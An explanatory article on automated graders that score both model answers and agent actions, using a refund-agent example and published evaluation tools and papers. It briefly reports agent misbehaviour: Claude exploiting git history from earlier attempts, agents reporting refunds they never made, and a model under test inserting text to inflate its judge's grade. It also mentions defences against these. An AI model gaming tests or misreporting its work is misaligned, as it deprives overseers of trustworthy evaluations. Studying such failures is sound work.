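# Can one automated grading system judge both model answers and agent actions?

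## What is an automated grader, and how can one system take both answers and actions?

An automated grader is a program or model that compares a piece of work with a standard and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. AI developers first built graders for text. A language model (a system that produces text in reply to text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) answered a few thousand test questions, and software marked the answers because nobody could mark them all by hand every time the model changed.

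Many of those models now work as agents. An agent calls tools, which are functions that let it search a database, edit a file or send a payment. It receives each tool's result and continues until it writes a closing message. Most of its work changes something outside the conversation, and the closing message only describes those changes and may describe them falsely. Several makers of grading software have extended their text graders to cover agents instead of writing a second system.

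In the simplest case a grader is a function of two inputs:

score = g(work, criterion)

For a quiz question the work is a string such as "Paris" and the criterion is the reference answer. For an agent, "the work" needs breaking up. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The *trajectory* is the record of the run: the agent's stated reasoning, its actions, and what it observed after each. The *environment state* is the set of files, database rows, pages and settings that the agent's actions can change. Somebody has to choose which part of all this the grader receives, and that part is the grader's *view*. So for agents the function looks more like this:

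score = g(view(trajectory, environment state), criterion)

### One request, graded twice

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The lamp cost $40 and was part of a $95 order. Shop policy allows the support agent to refund a damaged item only after verifying the customer's identity. The agent works for a minute, then apologizes and says that it has refunded $40 to the customer's card and that the money should arrive within five days.

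Judged as text, the reply looks correct and polite, as it should be. Judging it as a report of actions also requires checking whether the shop's refund table holds one new row, for $40, against this order, and whether the identity check came before the payment. The same reply, word for word, could follow a correct refund, a refund of the whole $95, a correct refund with no identity check, or no refund at all. (The last is a *false success*, a failed run that the agent reports as completed.) A grader that receives only the reply has identical input in all four cases, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. Any grader with a restricted view of the run has some limit of this kind.

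Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human, and all three are useful for grading the refund. A *coded check* is a grader written in ordinary code, such as a query that fetches the refund row and compares the amount with 40. It is fast, costs little to run and gives the same result each time, but it can fail valid work that its author did not foresee. For example, a check that searches the reply for "$40" fails a reply that says "forty dollars".

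A *model judge* is a language model used as a grader. It receives the request, the reply and a rubric (a written list of what good work looks like), and returns a grade, usually with a reason. It can assess tone, which code does badly. But it costs more than code, can give the same reply different grades, and must be calibrated against human graders. Human experts are slower and more expensive still. Anthropic treats their judgement as the standard for both code graders and model judges. It advises builders to use code where possible, model judges where code isn't enough, and people sparingly, for validation.

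It would be easy to conclude that model judges are for answers and coded checks are for actions. The kind of grader and the kind of evidence are separate choices, though. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, offers both kinds for trajectories in the package that LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes. The coded version compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list, in one of four modes:

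- *strict* requires the same calls in the same order;
- *unordered* drops the order;
- *subset* forbids calls that are not on the list;
- *superset* requires everything on the list and allows extras.

The model judge takes the same trajectory and a rubric. Both graders return a record with the same fields (a name, a score, a comment), so their scores can be collected in the same way. For the refund, strict mode would enforce the identity check before the payment, but it would also fail an agent that harmlessly looked up the order history in between.

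Anthropic's guide has its own refund example, which applies four graders to one run. A model judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it fetched. A state check requires a ticket marked as resolved and a refund marked as processed. A tool-call check requires an identity verification, a refund of at most $100, and a confirmation message. The last check caps the conversation at ten turns. The wrong $95 refund for the lamp would satisfy every coded condition on the payment, because it is under $100 and its status is "processed". The listing also doesn't require the identity check to come first. Anthropic offers the example to illustrate grader types, so these gaps are not a serious fault, but they show that a grader can check an agent's actions without checking whether the refund was correct.

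### From the task to a stored run

A *task* fixes the inputs and the criteria for success. A quiz question needs a prompt and a reference answer, while the refund needs the customer's message, the policy, the tools, and a working copy of the shop with this order in it. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, along with a reference solution that is known to be correct and passes all the graders. For the refund, a short script that verifies the customer and refunds $40 would be enough. If the script fails, the task or the graders are faulty.

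The system then starts a run in a fresh copy of the shop. A fresh copy matters more here than it does for text, because if an earlier run left its $40 refund in the table, an agent that does nothing will pass a check of the table. Leftovers can also help an agent in ways the task's author never considered. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the saved record of changes to code) from previous attempts.

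When the run ends, the system has to keep both the trajectory and the final state of the environment, which Anthropic calls the transcript and the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a booking in its last message, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A text-grading system already handles storage well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes an evaluation framework named Inspect, which writes a log for every task it evaluates, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, a user can take a log from months ago and score it again with a different grader or judge model, without paying to run the tested model again. For a quiz answer, the log holds everything a grader needs. For the refund, a new judge can use the log to mark the apology again next year,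 but the copy of the shop will be gone by then. A grader can check the refund table later only if someone saved the table, or the result of a query on it, before the environment closed.

### Choosing the view

Some systems have an explicit setting for what the grader sees. Letta, which makes software for agents with persistent memory, places an extractor between the run and the grader, so that the grader receives only one piece of the trajectory. Letta's *Extractors* gives the sequence as agent response, extractor, submission text, grader, score. According to Letta's *Graders*, every grader, whether code or model, must specify an extractor and returns a number between 0 and 1.

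In the refund example, the extractor for the last message returns the apology, the extractor for tool arguments returns the amount the agent asked the payment tool to send, and the extractor for tool output returns the payment tool's response. Each is slightly more direct evidence of the refund than the one before. None of the nine extractors listed in Letta's *Built-in Extractors Reference* queries an outside database. Only one needs any state beyond the trajectory, and it fetches a block of the agent's own memory.

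Letta estimates that its last-message extractor suits 90% of use cases. That figure is a rule of thumb from a manual, not a survey result, but it fits the defaults elsewhere. Inspect's standard model judge receives only the original request and the final answer, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a separate option that adds the conversation. If someone moves from grading quiz answers to grading an agent that handles refunds and keeps these defaults, the judge will grade the agent's final message rather than whether it issued the refund correctly.

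A grader's view can also be too narrow because it leaves out a single field. Langfuse (2026), a platform for logging and evaluating applications built on language models, lets both its coded checks and its model judges receive an agent's tool calls. The user can pass either the tool names alone or the names with their arguments. If the user passes only the names, the grader can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $95 refund.

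Extraction can also cause a correct action to get a low score. When a Letta extractor finds nothing, it returns an empty string, which typically scores 0. If the grader's author wrote `process_refund` but the shop's tool is called `issue_refund`, a correct refund gets zero.

### One interface for both kinds of evidence

Inspect is the clearest case of a single interface. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* defines a scorer, Inspect's word for a grader, as a function that takes the state of the task and a target and returns a score. One built-in scorer searches the model's final text for the target string. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* gives another scorer for a task in which the agent must create a file. It takes the same two inputs and returns the same kind of output, but it doesn't use the agent's text. It tries to read the file named by the target in the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the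 agent worked), and returns 1 if the file is there and 0 if not. Scorers can also run commands in the sandbox, so one could check a refund by querying the shop's database, provided that the sandbox contains the database.

OpenAI built its grading interface around templates. The types in *Graders* include a string check, a text similarity measure, a model that returns a score, and a user-written Python function. Each draws on named fields of the model's output, including one for the output text and another for the tool calls, so the user can switch a grader from the reply to the actions by changing a field name. Trace grading, a related feature, applies graders to the whole record of a run, including tool calls and handoffs between agents. *Evaluate agent workflows* suggests using it to check things such as whether the agent picked the right tool.

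The Python grader can confirm that the agent called the refund tool with the number 40. It has no network access, so it cannot check with the shop whether any money moved. A user who wants to know that has to find out another way.

OpenAI is now retiring this product. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the service shuts down on 30 November. The design will probably remain in use elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) directs users to Promptfoo, an open-source tool with the same building blocks (test data, prompts, models, and scoring criteria). OpenAI also warns them to validate any grader they recreate there, especially model judges.

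A module for Drupal, the open-source software for managing websites, may document the limits of its graders more clearly than any other system. Drupal's *Graders* lists ten graders and records whether each one observes actions. Of the two that do, one compares the agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls and can also check their arguments and order. The other ignores the reply and queries the live website. The remaining eight score the text, so an agent that reports a change it never made scores as well as one that made it. If a user tests an agent without either of the action-observing graders, the software labels the setup "Text only".

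Two of the eight, both model judges, get some information from the record of tool calls. They receive the tools' names and arguments but not what the tools returned. They see only the type of a structured argument, so a refund amount inside a nested argument would appear as the word "array". Drupal also distinguishes an empty record from a missing one. A missing record means only that nobody knows what ran, while an empty record means that the agent ran and called no tools, which is strong evidence against a reply that claims a refund.

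### Adding up the scores

When several graders score the same run, the rule for combining their scores can hide a failure that one of them caught. Anthropic describes two basic rules, one requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold and a stricter one requiring every grader to pass. Drupal converts every score to a scale from 0 to 5 and takes the average. A run in which a refund never happened could get 5 from each of four text graders and 0 from a database check, for an average of 4 out of 5. The same run would fail if every grader had to pass.

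The order of graders can also matter. Inspect has a mode that runs graders in sequence and stops as soon as one passes the work, so an expensive judge only handles work that cheap checks did not pass. UK AISI cautions that the early graders must not be prone to passing bad work. If a search for "refunded $40" runs first, it will pass an agent that falsely reports the refund, and the database check that follows will never run.

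Some runs end up ungraded, perhaps because the judge returned something unreadable. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct, one wrong, one on which the scoring code crashed, and one on which the judge's verdict was unreadable. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. Letta records a failed grading as 0, so the same four samples would average 1/4. Both numbers are correct under their own rules, but a reader who compares them without knowing those rules will draw a false conclusion about the agent.

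Agents also vary between attempts, so builders run each task several times. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k do. A shop with real customers should care about pass^k. If the agent refunds correctly in 75% of runs, and the runs are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

### What carries over and what does not

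Much of a grading system can be the same for answers and actions. One scheduler can start thousands of runs of either kind, and both can use the same logging, score format, connection to the judge model and code for averaging results.

With one shared system, tedious precautions only have to be got right once. The model under test writes part of the text that the judge receives, and could include a sentence designed to raise its own grade. UK AISI marks the boundaries of the submission with a random code generated after the model has finished, so the submission cannot contain a convincing forgery of the boundary. The model also writes an agent's tool arguments, and Drupal tells the judge to treat these as data and follow no instructions in them.

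Every environment needs its own reset, state capture and check. The reset returns the shop to a known starting point. State capture gives the grader the refund table, or a query on it. Writing the check takes someone who knows that a correct outcome is one row of $40 and no change to the rest of the order. The file check in Inspect is only a few lines long because a file is about the simplest outcome to check. For agents that operate a whole desktop computer, Anthropic cites OSWorld, a test suite whose scripts inspect files, application settings, database contents and parts of the screen, but none of that code would help check the refund.

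A shared score format also has a drawback, which is that it makes different kinds of scores look alike. Drupal's check of the live website uses the same 0-to-5 scale as its judge of relevance, but it only returns 0 or 5. The two scores can be averaged, but the result has no obvious meaning.

Builders accept the awkwardness because they want to use the same grade for three purposes. They use it to measure how good an agent is, to pick the best of several attempts or candidate agents, and to train a model, where the grade serves as the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI offered its graders for both evaluation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task), and in its specified response for a grader test run, the field for the overall result is named "reward". With one system, a team defines a correct refund and validates its judge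 only once, and it trains for the same thing it later measures.

The three uses call for slightly different scores. For training, OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as the work improves, because a pass or fail gives the training process little information. An agent that verifies the customer and identifies the broken lamp but never sends the money would get partial credit. A pass or fail is more useful to a manager deciding whether to put the agent in front of customers. A team can produce both kinds of score from the same graders by changing the rule that combines their results. The graders' errors are harder to avoid, and selection and training carry them into the agent.

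### Measuring the grader

To find out how often a grader is wrong, someone has to determine the correct grade for each run in a sample, usually by reviewing the run carefully and checking the database. The table shows invented results for one model judge grading 100 refund runs.

| What happened | Judge flags a fault | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund wrong or missing | 16 | 4 | 20 |
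| Refund correct | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The judge is right on 88 runs, so its accuracy is 88%. That is only 8 points higher than the 80% a judge would score by passing every run without looking.

Precision and recall are more informative, but both depend on what counts as a positive, which here is a fault. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are faulty. The grader flags 24 runs and 16 are faulty, so its precision is 67%. *Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the grader flags. It catches 16 of 20, so its recall is 80%. A *false alarm* is a flag on a run with nothing wrong. The grader flags 8 of the 80 correct refunds, so its false alarm rate is 10%. Some researchers report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 73% here.

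If a positive instead means a success, the judge passes 76 runs, of which 72 are correct, for a precision of 95%. It passes 72 of the 80 correct refunds, for a recall of 90%. These figures look far better for the same judge and runs because successes are common in this sample and faults are rare.

The overall pass rate can mislead in a different way. The judge marks 76% of refunds as successful, but the true figure is 80%. The gap is only four points because the judge's 8 false alarms and 4 missed faults partly cancel. That may be accurate enough for a rough success rate, but anyone using the results to find customers who did not get their money would miss 4 of them and investigate 8 false cases.

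The *base rate* is the share of runs that are actually positive, and precision depends heavily on it. In the table, 20% of refunds are faulty. Suppose the agent improves until only 2% are, while the judge still catches 80% of faulty refunds and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge catches 16 of the 20 faulty ones and also flags 98 of the 980 correct ones. Precision for faults falls from 67% to 14%, and a person who reviews the flagged runs will find nothing wrong in six out of seven.

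## How far does one scoring method carry across kinds of task?

The judge in the invented refund table could only pass or fail a run. That is too coarse for choosing the best of several attempts, because many will get the same verdict. A general grader would give finer scores and need no training or new code when the work changed from an essay to a shell session.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) probably makes the best case that one system can grade both model answers and agent actions. It uses one scoring formula to choose among attempts at command-line tasks, software repairs, work with medical records and mathematics problems, and to compare videos of robots.

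### The expected grade

A model judge writes its grade as a token, the unit of text that a language model produces in one step. Before producing a token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An ordinary judge outputs one grade, normally the most likely, and discards the other probabilities. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities.

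Suppose a judge grades two refund runs on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Printed grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Run B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

Run A's expected grade is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2, and run B's, calculated the same way, is 3.8. An ordinary judge gives both runs a 4, so they tie. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, an ordinary judge gave tied scores in about 27% of comparisons.

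The full formula adds two more averages:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here x is the task and τ is the trajectory. The inner sum, which is the calculation in the table, multiplies the probability of each of the G possible grade tokens v_g by φ(v_g), the number that token stands for, and adds the results. The outer sums average this over K repeated evaluations and C separate criteria. Kwok and colleagues used 20 grades, eight repetitions and three criteria in most of their experiments. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the trajectory meets every requirement of the task, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs and tool results contain no signs of failure.

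The method used by Kwok and colleagues draws on earlier ideas. In 2023, G-Eval weighted grades by their probabilities. In 2024, generative verifiers scored a solution by the probability that a specially trained model would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Kwok and colleagues apply the idea to whole trajectories without the special training.

Each part of the method was tested on pairs of Terminal-Bench trajectories, one successful and one failed, by counting how often the successful one scored higher. Going from one grade token to 20 raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and going from one evaluation to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%. Repeating the evaluation more times reduces random error, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

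To choose among many candidates, the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns each pair of scores into a preference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The two refund runs rescale to 0.80 and 0.70, so run A beats run B with a "probability" of 52.5%. Since the scores can differ by at most 1, this value never exceeds 73%. It is better read as a weighted vote than as the chance that run A is the correct one.

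Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation as the number of candidates grows, so a first round compares each candidate with only two others. Each candidate is shown first in one comparison and second in the other, to offset any bias the judge has toward one position. The top candidates from this round become pivots, and every other candidate is then compared only with them. In a test with 20 candidates for each Terminal-Bench task, using nine pivots took 9,630 comparisons and chose a successful run for 67.1% of tasks. Comparing all pairs took 13,111 comparisons and chose a successful run for 67.4%.

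### What the four headline results measure

Kwok and colleagues report four headline percentages side by side. Three are agents' success rates, and only the robotics figure is the grader's accuracy.

| Benchmark | Work | Average single attempt | Headline result | What the headline measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Command-line tasks | 83.1% | 86.5% | Agent success after the grader chose one of five attempts |
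| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 76.1% | 78.2% | Agent success after the grader chose one of three attempts |
| MedAgentBench | Tasks in simulated health records | 70.2% | 73.3% | Agent success after the grader chose one of five attempts |
| RoboRewardBench | Videos of robots | Not applicable | 87.4% | How often the grader picked the video that shows more progress |

With the grader choosing among its attempts, the agent succeeded on 86.5% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, compared with 83.1% without a grader. That is a gain of about three tasks out of 89. A perfect chooser would have reached 92.1% on the same attempts, so the grader captured a little over a third of the available gain. The grader's own accuracy on pairs was about 78%.

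On SWE-bench Verified the grader captured about a quarter of the available gain. The three attempts came from three different models, and the best of these, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% by itself. Choosing among the three therefore beat simply using that model by 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 issues. (The benchmark's own tests also contain errors, so a difference this small needs some caution.)

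The gains are larger when the attempts vary more. In the test with 20 candidates per task, a single attempt succeeded only 52.6% of the time, so even the tournament that used less compute added more than 14 percentage points. The method also did well in robotics, where an ordinary judge using the same model picked the right video 70.8% of the time and the best reward model trained specifically for robotics reached 81.4%.

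Kwok and colleagues also used the method on mathematics, where the model writes text and changes nothing in an environment. It raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from the AIME competition and from 52.0% to 73.3% on problems from HMMT, another competition. An earlier method that also compares solutions in pairs reached 86.0% on AIME and the same 73.3% on HMMT, but used more comparisons. So one formula seems to work for choosing among both answers and trajectories.

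### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The other never checked the new query against the original on the real database, and it failed. Kwok and colleagues graded this pair 100 times by three methods:

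| Method | Correct run ahead | Tie | Failed run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed grade, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Using the expected grade puts the correct run ahead 13 points more often than using the printed grade and settling ties with a coin, or 21 points with the finer scale. The printed grade put the correct run ahead 12 times and left 88 ties, so coin flips would raise its total to about 56 on average, compared with 69 for the expected grade. The expected grade also put the failed run ahead 31 times, which the printed grade never did. A team that sends ties to a human reviewer might therefore prefer the printed grade.

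The method's main practical limit is that it needs token probabilities, which several leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, do not expose through their public interfaces. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues have GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both trajectories, then pass it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities are available. With one evaluation per pair, this workaround was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the grades GPT-5.5 wrote itself.

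However, GPT-5.5 tied on 10.9% of pairs, and the test counts a tie as a miss. With random tie-breaking, GPT-5.5 alone would score about 80.4%. The result is similar with 16 evaluations, where the two models together score 81.2% and GPT-5.5 with random tie-breaking would score about 81.6%. On this test, the second model seems to add nothing beyond what random tie-breaking would. That does not undermine the database example or the robotics result, but a reported gain over a judge that often ties should first be compared with the gain from random tie-breaking.

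### Why ranking is easier than passing or failing

A scoring error that affects every attempt at a task equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can change a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose run A should score 4.2 and run B 3.8, but the rubric is too lenient about refunds and adds 0.5 to both. Run A is still ahead, 4.7 to 4.3, so a system that picks the better run makes the same choice. But if the pass mark is 4, run B now passes when it should have failed.

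*Mobile-R1* (2025) used GPT-4o, now an old model, to grade runs from 0 to 4 when training agents that operate phones. When three people regraded 30 of the runs, their majority grade matched GPT-4o's on 21 and differed by one level on the other nine. The training procedure compares each run with its group's average, so part of any shared error drops out. Thirty runs is a small sample, but a judge that is often one level off can still be useful for ranking.

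A ranking also doesn't show whether the best candidate is good enough. On 7.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, all five attempts had failed, and the tournament still returned a winner. A shop that picks the best of five refund runs still needs a pass/fail check before it sends the money, because all five could have the wrong amount.

The scores from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* are awkward to use for that second step. The judge sees both runs in one prompt, so a run's score can depend on which other run it is compared with. Scores also tend to rise during failed runs, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed. The rank correlation between a step's position and its score was 0.85 for successful Terminal-Bench runs and 0.77 for failed ones.

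Turning a continuous score into a verdict requires a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer failed runs pass but rejects more successful ones. *SeekJudge* (2026), which presents a judge for agents that operate computers, reports results across thresholds as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores above a randomly chosen failed one. The AUC was 0.935 on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories, and 0.920 and 0.808 on two other benchmarks. These figures measure how well the scores separate successful runs from failed ones, but anyone who needs a verdict still has to choose a threshold.

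Ranking two trajectories can also be hard. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tool-using trajectories in which the worse one looks plausible. Sometimes they made the worse one by slightly changing the agent's text in a good trajectory, keeping the tool calls and results the same. The judges they tested did much worse on long trajectories. Even two human annotators agreed less on complex planning (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on refusals of unsafe requests (0.86).

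### The same scale with different questions

The formula in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* is general, but its prompt has blanks for the domain and the criteria, and somebody has to fill them in. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, go further and switch between two complete judge prompts. They trained an agent that analyzes data and records how each of its claims follows from the raw files. One model, GPT-4o mini, grades the agent's final claims from 0 to 3:

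- If the task has a reference answer, the prompt asks about accuracy, completeness and invented facts.
- If the task is open-ended research, the prompt asks about relevance, depth and sound logic, and adds a short summary of the run so that the judge can check the claims against it.

The same claim can deserve different grades under the two prompts. If an agent correctly reports that third-quarter revenue grew 12.3%, the claim deserves a 3 when that is the reference answer. In response to an open-ended request, it probably deserves a 2, the grade for relevant claims that mostly state the obvious. This matters little in training, because the procedure compares runs at the same task, which are all graded with the same prompt. But it would be a problem in a report that averaged grades over both kinds of task.

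The switch between prompts depends on whether a reference answer exists. Both prompts are for grading the final claims, so the switch is not between grading answers and grading actions. Jin and colleagues grade the rest of the run separately. They use code to calculate the share of the agent's programs that ran without an error, and a third prompt to check whether each recorded inference follows from its premises. In the combined training score, the code-based part has the largest weight (0.40, against 0.35 for the final claims and 0.15 for the inferences).

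The separate parts appear to matter. The full method scored 73.7 on Jin and colleagues' overall measure. Training only on the grade for the final claims gave 65.4, lower than the 70.4 they got without any reinforcement learning (training on a reward).

More direct evidence shows that a question suited to one kind of task can hurt accuracy on another. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models, which answer fixed questions about a text with probabilities and write no text themselves. In one test, GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each prompt, and the decision model was asked whether a response agreed with it. When choosing the best of four responses, this raised the accuracy of Kev-4B, a small model, from 45% to 80% on mathematics problems but lowered it from 45% to 28% on requests with precise instructions, where random choice would score 25%. This is probably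 because a mathematics problem has one correct answer, while many different texts can follow the same instructions. A refund has both kinds of content, so a reference amount of $40 would help a judge, but a reference apology might not.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* has a related gap in its evidence on training. Kwok and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning experiments as limited to single-turn settings, so the evidence doesn't cover training agents that work over many turns, such as the refund agent. In one experiment, a model learned to solve mathematics problems with about 10% fewer training steps. In the other, a simulated robot reached the same success rates with roughly 1.8 times fewer steps.

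### Does skill at judging answers predict skill at judging trajectories?

No published study seems to have set out to measure how far one scoring method carries across kinds of task, although one may exist that is hard to find. Some related work shows that judging agents is difficult. *ToolRM* (2025) found significant gaps in how well leading language models and specialized reward models of that time judged tool use. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for reward models test only single responses. But low scores on judging trajectories don't show whether a method carries across tasks unless the same judges are also tested on answers.

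Subramanian comes closest to answering this, because he ran the same 18 judges (the 14 decision models and four generative judges) on both model answers and agent trajectories. Three of his benchmarks ask the judge to pick the best of two or four answers. On AgentRewardBench, he used AUC to measure how well each judge separated successful web-agent trajectories from failed ones. I calculated from his tables that the judges' average accuracy on the three answer benchmarks has a correlation of about 0.77 with their AUC on the trajectories. Without the four generative judges, the correlation drops to about 0.64.

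Claude Opus 5.5 was the best judge of both, with an average of 91.5% on answers and an AUC of 0.933 on trajectories. Further down, the order is less reliable:

| Judge | Average accuracy on answers | AUC on trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 91.5% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 85.0% | 0.907 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73.5% | 0.874 |
| Clef | 71.2% | 0.906 |
| Kev-4B | 65.2% | 0.887 |

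Clef was almost 14 points behind GPT-5.6 on answers but nearly level with it on trajectories. Kev-4B was the worst of all 18 judges on answers, yet it beat Haiku on trajectories. Some of these changes in ranking are probably noise, because there were only 292 trajectories and all 18 judges scored between 0.870 and 0.933 on them, so small sampling errors can reorder them. A team could reasonably use answer benchmarks to shortlist judges, but not to make the final choice.

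The AUC also measures only how well a judge ranks runs. Two judges with the same AUC can need different pass thresholds, so even a high correlation here would not show that a threshold chosen on model answers works for agents.

Skill at judging answers may also fail to carry over to agent actions because an agent's trajectory can be far longer than an answer. On ordinary answer comparisons, five of the decision models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but on a benchmark with long inputs, even the strongest decision models trailed it by 10 to 12 points. d1-ultra, one of the two best decision models on answers, accepts only about 32,000 tokens of input. It left 92 of the 243 long items unanswered and scored 45.9%.

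## What can a grader not detect from the evidence it is shown?

A judge misses any part of a long trajectory that does not fit in its context window. Showing a judge only the request and the final reply, a common default, leaves out far more and makes some faults impossible for any model to detect.

### The argument from the restricted view

In the lamp example, a refund made without the identity check can end in the same reply as a proper one. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't catch the missing check, for three reasons:

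1. The judge's verdict depends only on its input. (If the judge is partly random, its input still fixes the probability of each verdict.)
2. The input consists of the request and the final reply.
3. The fault changes neither of them.

So the judge is exactly as likely to flag the faulty run as a clean run with the same reply. None of the premises depends on how capable the judge is. A better model might flag fewer runs overall, but it would still flag both kinds at the same rate.

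Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, states the general limit that if a fault doesn't change the evidence shown to the judge, the expected difference in flag rates between cases with and without the fault is zero. The same limit can make a judge reject good work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists "invisible state change" among the reasons judges mark successful runs as failures. In these cases, the agent did change the setting or delete the item, but no screenshot showed it.

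*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether stronger models could compensate for missing evidence. Zhu and Pu generated logs in which an agent picks a wrong reference early on and, several steps later, updates the wrong record. The faulty logs came in pairs that ended in the same failure, but the fault began at a different step in each. Blanking out the field that recorded the agent's choice made the two logs in each pair identical, byte for byte. Zhu and Pu asked five models where each fault began. With the full logs, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 99.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5 100%. With the field blanked out, all five scored zero.

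The models scored lower than the argument alone requires, because a model that gives the same answer for both logs could still be right about one of them. But 98.1% of their answers named the later step, where the wrong reference took effect. The evidence a judge needs also depends on the question. In another of Zhu and Pu's tests, all five models detected almost every failure when shown any of several cut-down views, but they almost never found where it began.

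A judge that must return pass or fail cannot decline to answer when evidence is missing, and a capable model that can decline may still give an answer. Zhu and Pu told models to report insufficient evidence whenever more than one starting point fitted the log. On identical pairs that still contained plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single starting point anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before answering lowered the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but did not change the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more of the cases that it could have answered (34.0%, up from 24.3%).

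### Comparing each faulty run with its clean parent

A judge can have a respectable recall on faults that it cannot detect, because a judge that flags many runs will flag some faulty ones along the way. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, deals with this by making each faulty run from a clean one, its *clean parent*, and measuring *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

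Suppose someone removes the identity check from 50 correct refund runs, and a judge flags 20 of the 50 faulty versions, for a recall of 40%. If it also flags 20 of the 50 originals, Δ (the difference between the two flag rates) is zero, and the judge has not detected the missing check. If it flags only two of the originals, Δ is 0.36. A judge that flags every run has a recall of 100% but a Δ of zero.

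*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) follows a similar rule for judges that review an agent's planned steps before it acts. Whenever the paper reports the share of faults caught, it also reports the share of clean plans rejected.

Mohammadi also divides faults by their effect on the outcome. A *silent* fault leaves the required outcome intact, and a *loud* fault breaks it. Refunding the correct $40 without an identity check is silent, while refunding $95 instead is loud. A loud fault may not show in the agent's reply, since an agent can refund $95 and report $40.

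### Six faults at a simulated support desk

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, and confirm that the order is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and its reply must say only what the tool results support. The payment tool does not enforce any of these rules, and will refund an order even if the agent never checked its eligibility.

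A fixed script carries out each task correctly. To create a fault, Mohammadi's software edits the script's actions at one step and runs the edited version in a fresh copy of the environment, so every tool result is real. The edit determines the fault's type and location, so nobody has to label the runs by hand. The test set has 400 runs, with 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six fault types.

Two of the judges use the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, which is small by current standards. One receives only the request and the reply, with instructions not to treat the lack of visible steps as evidence of a fault. The other receives the whole trajectory, with instructions to check each step.

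| Fault | What the agent does | Outcome | Does the reply change? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Silent | No | 34% | 100% |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a made-up product code | Silent | No | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Silent or loud | No | 74% | 100% |
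| Ignored result | Refunds more than the authorized amount | Loud | No | 76% | 100% |
| Early stop | Sends a holding message and does nothing more | Loud | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise | Adds a false statement to the reply | Silent | Yes | 50% | 18% |
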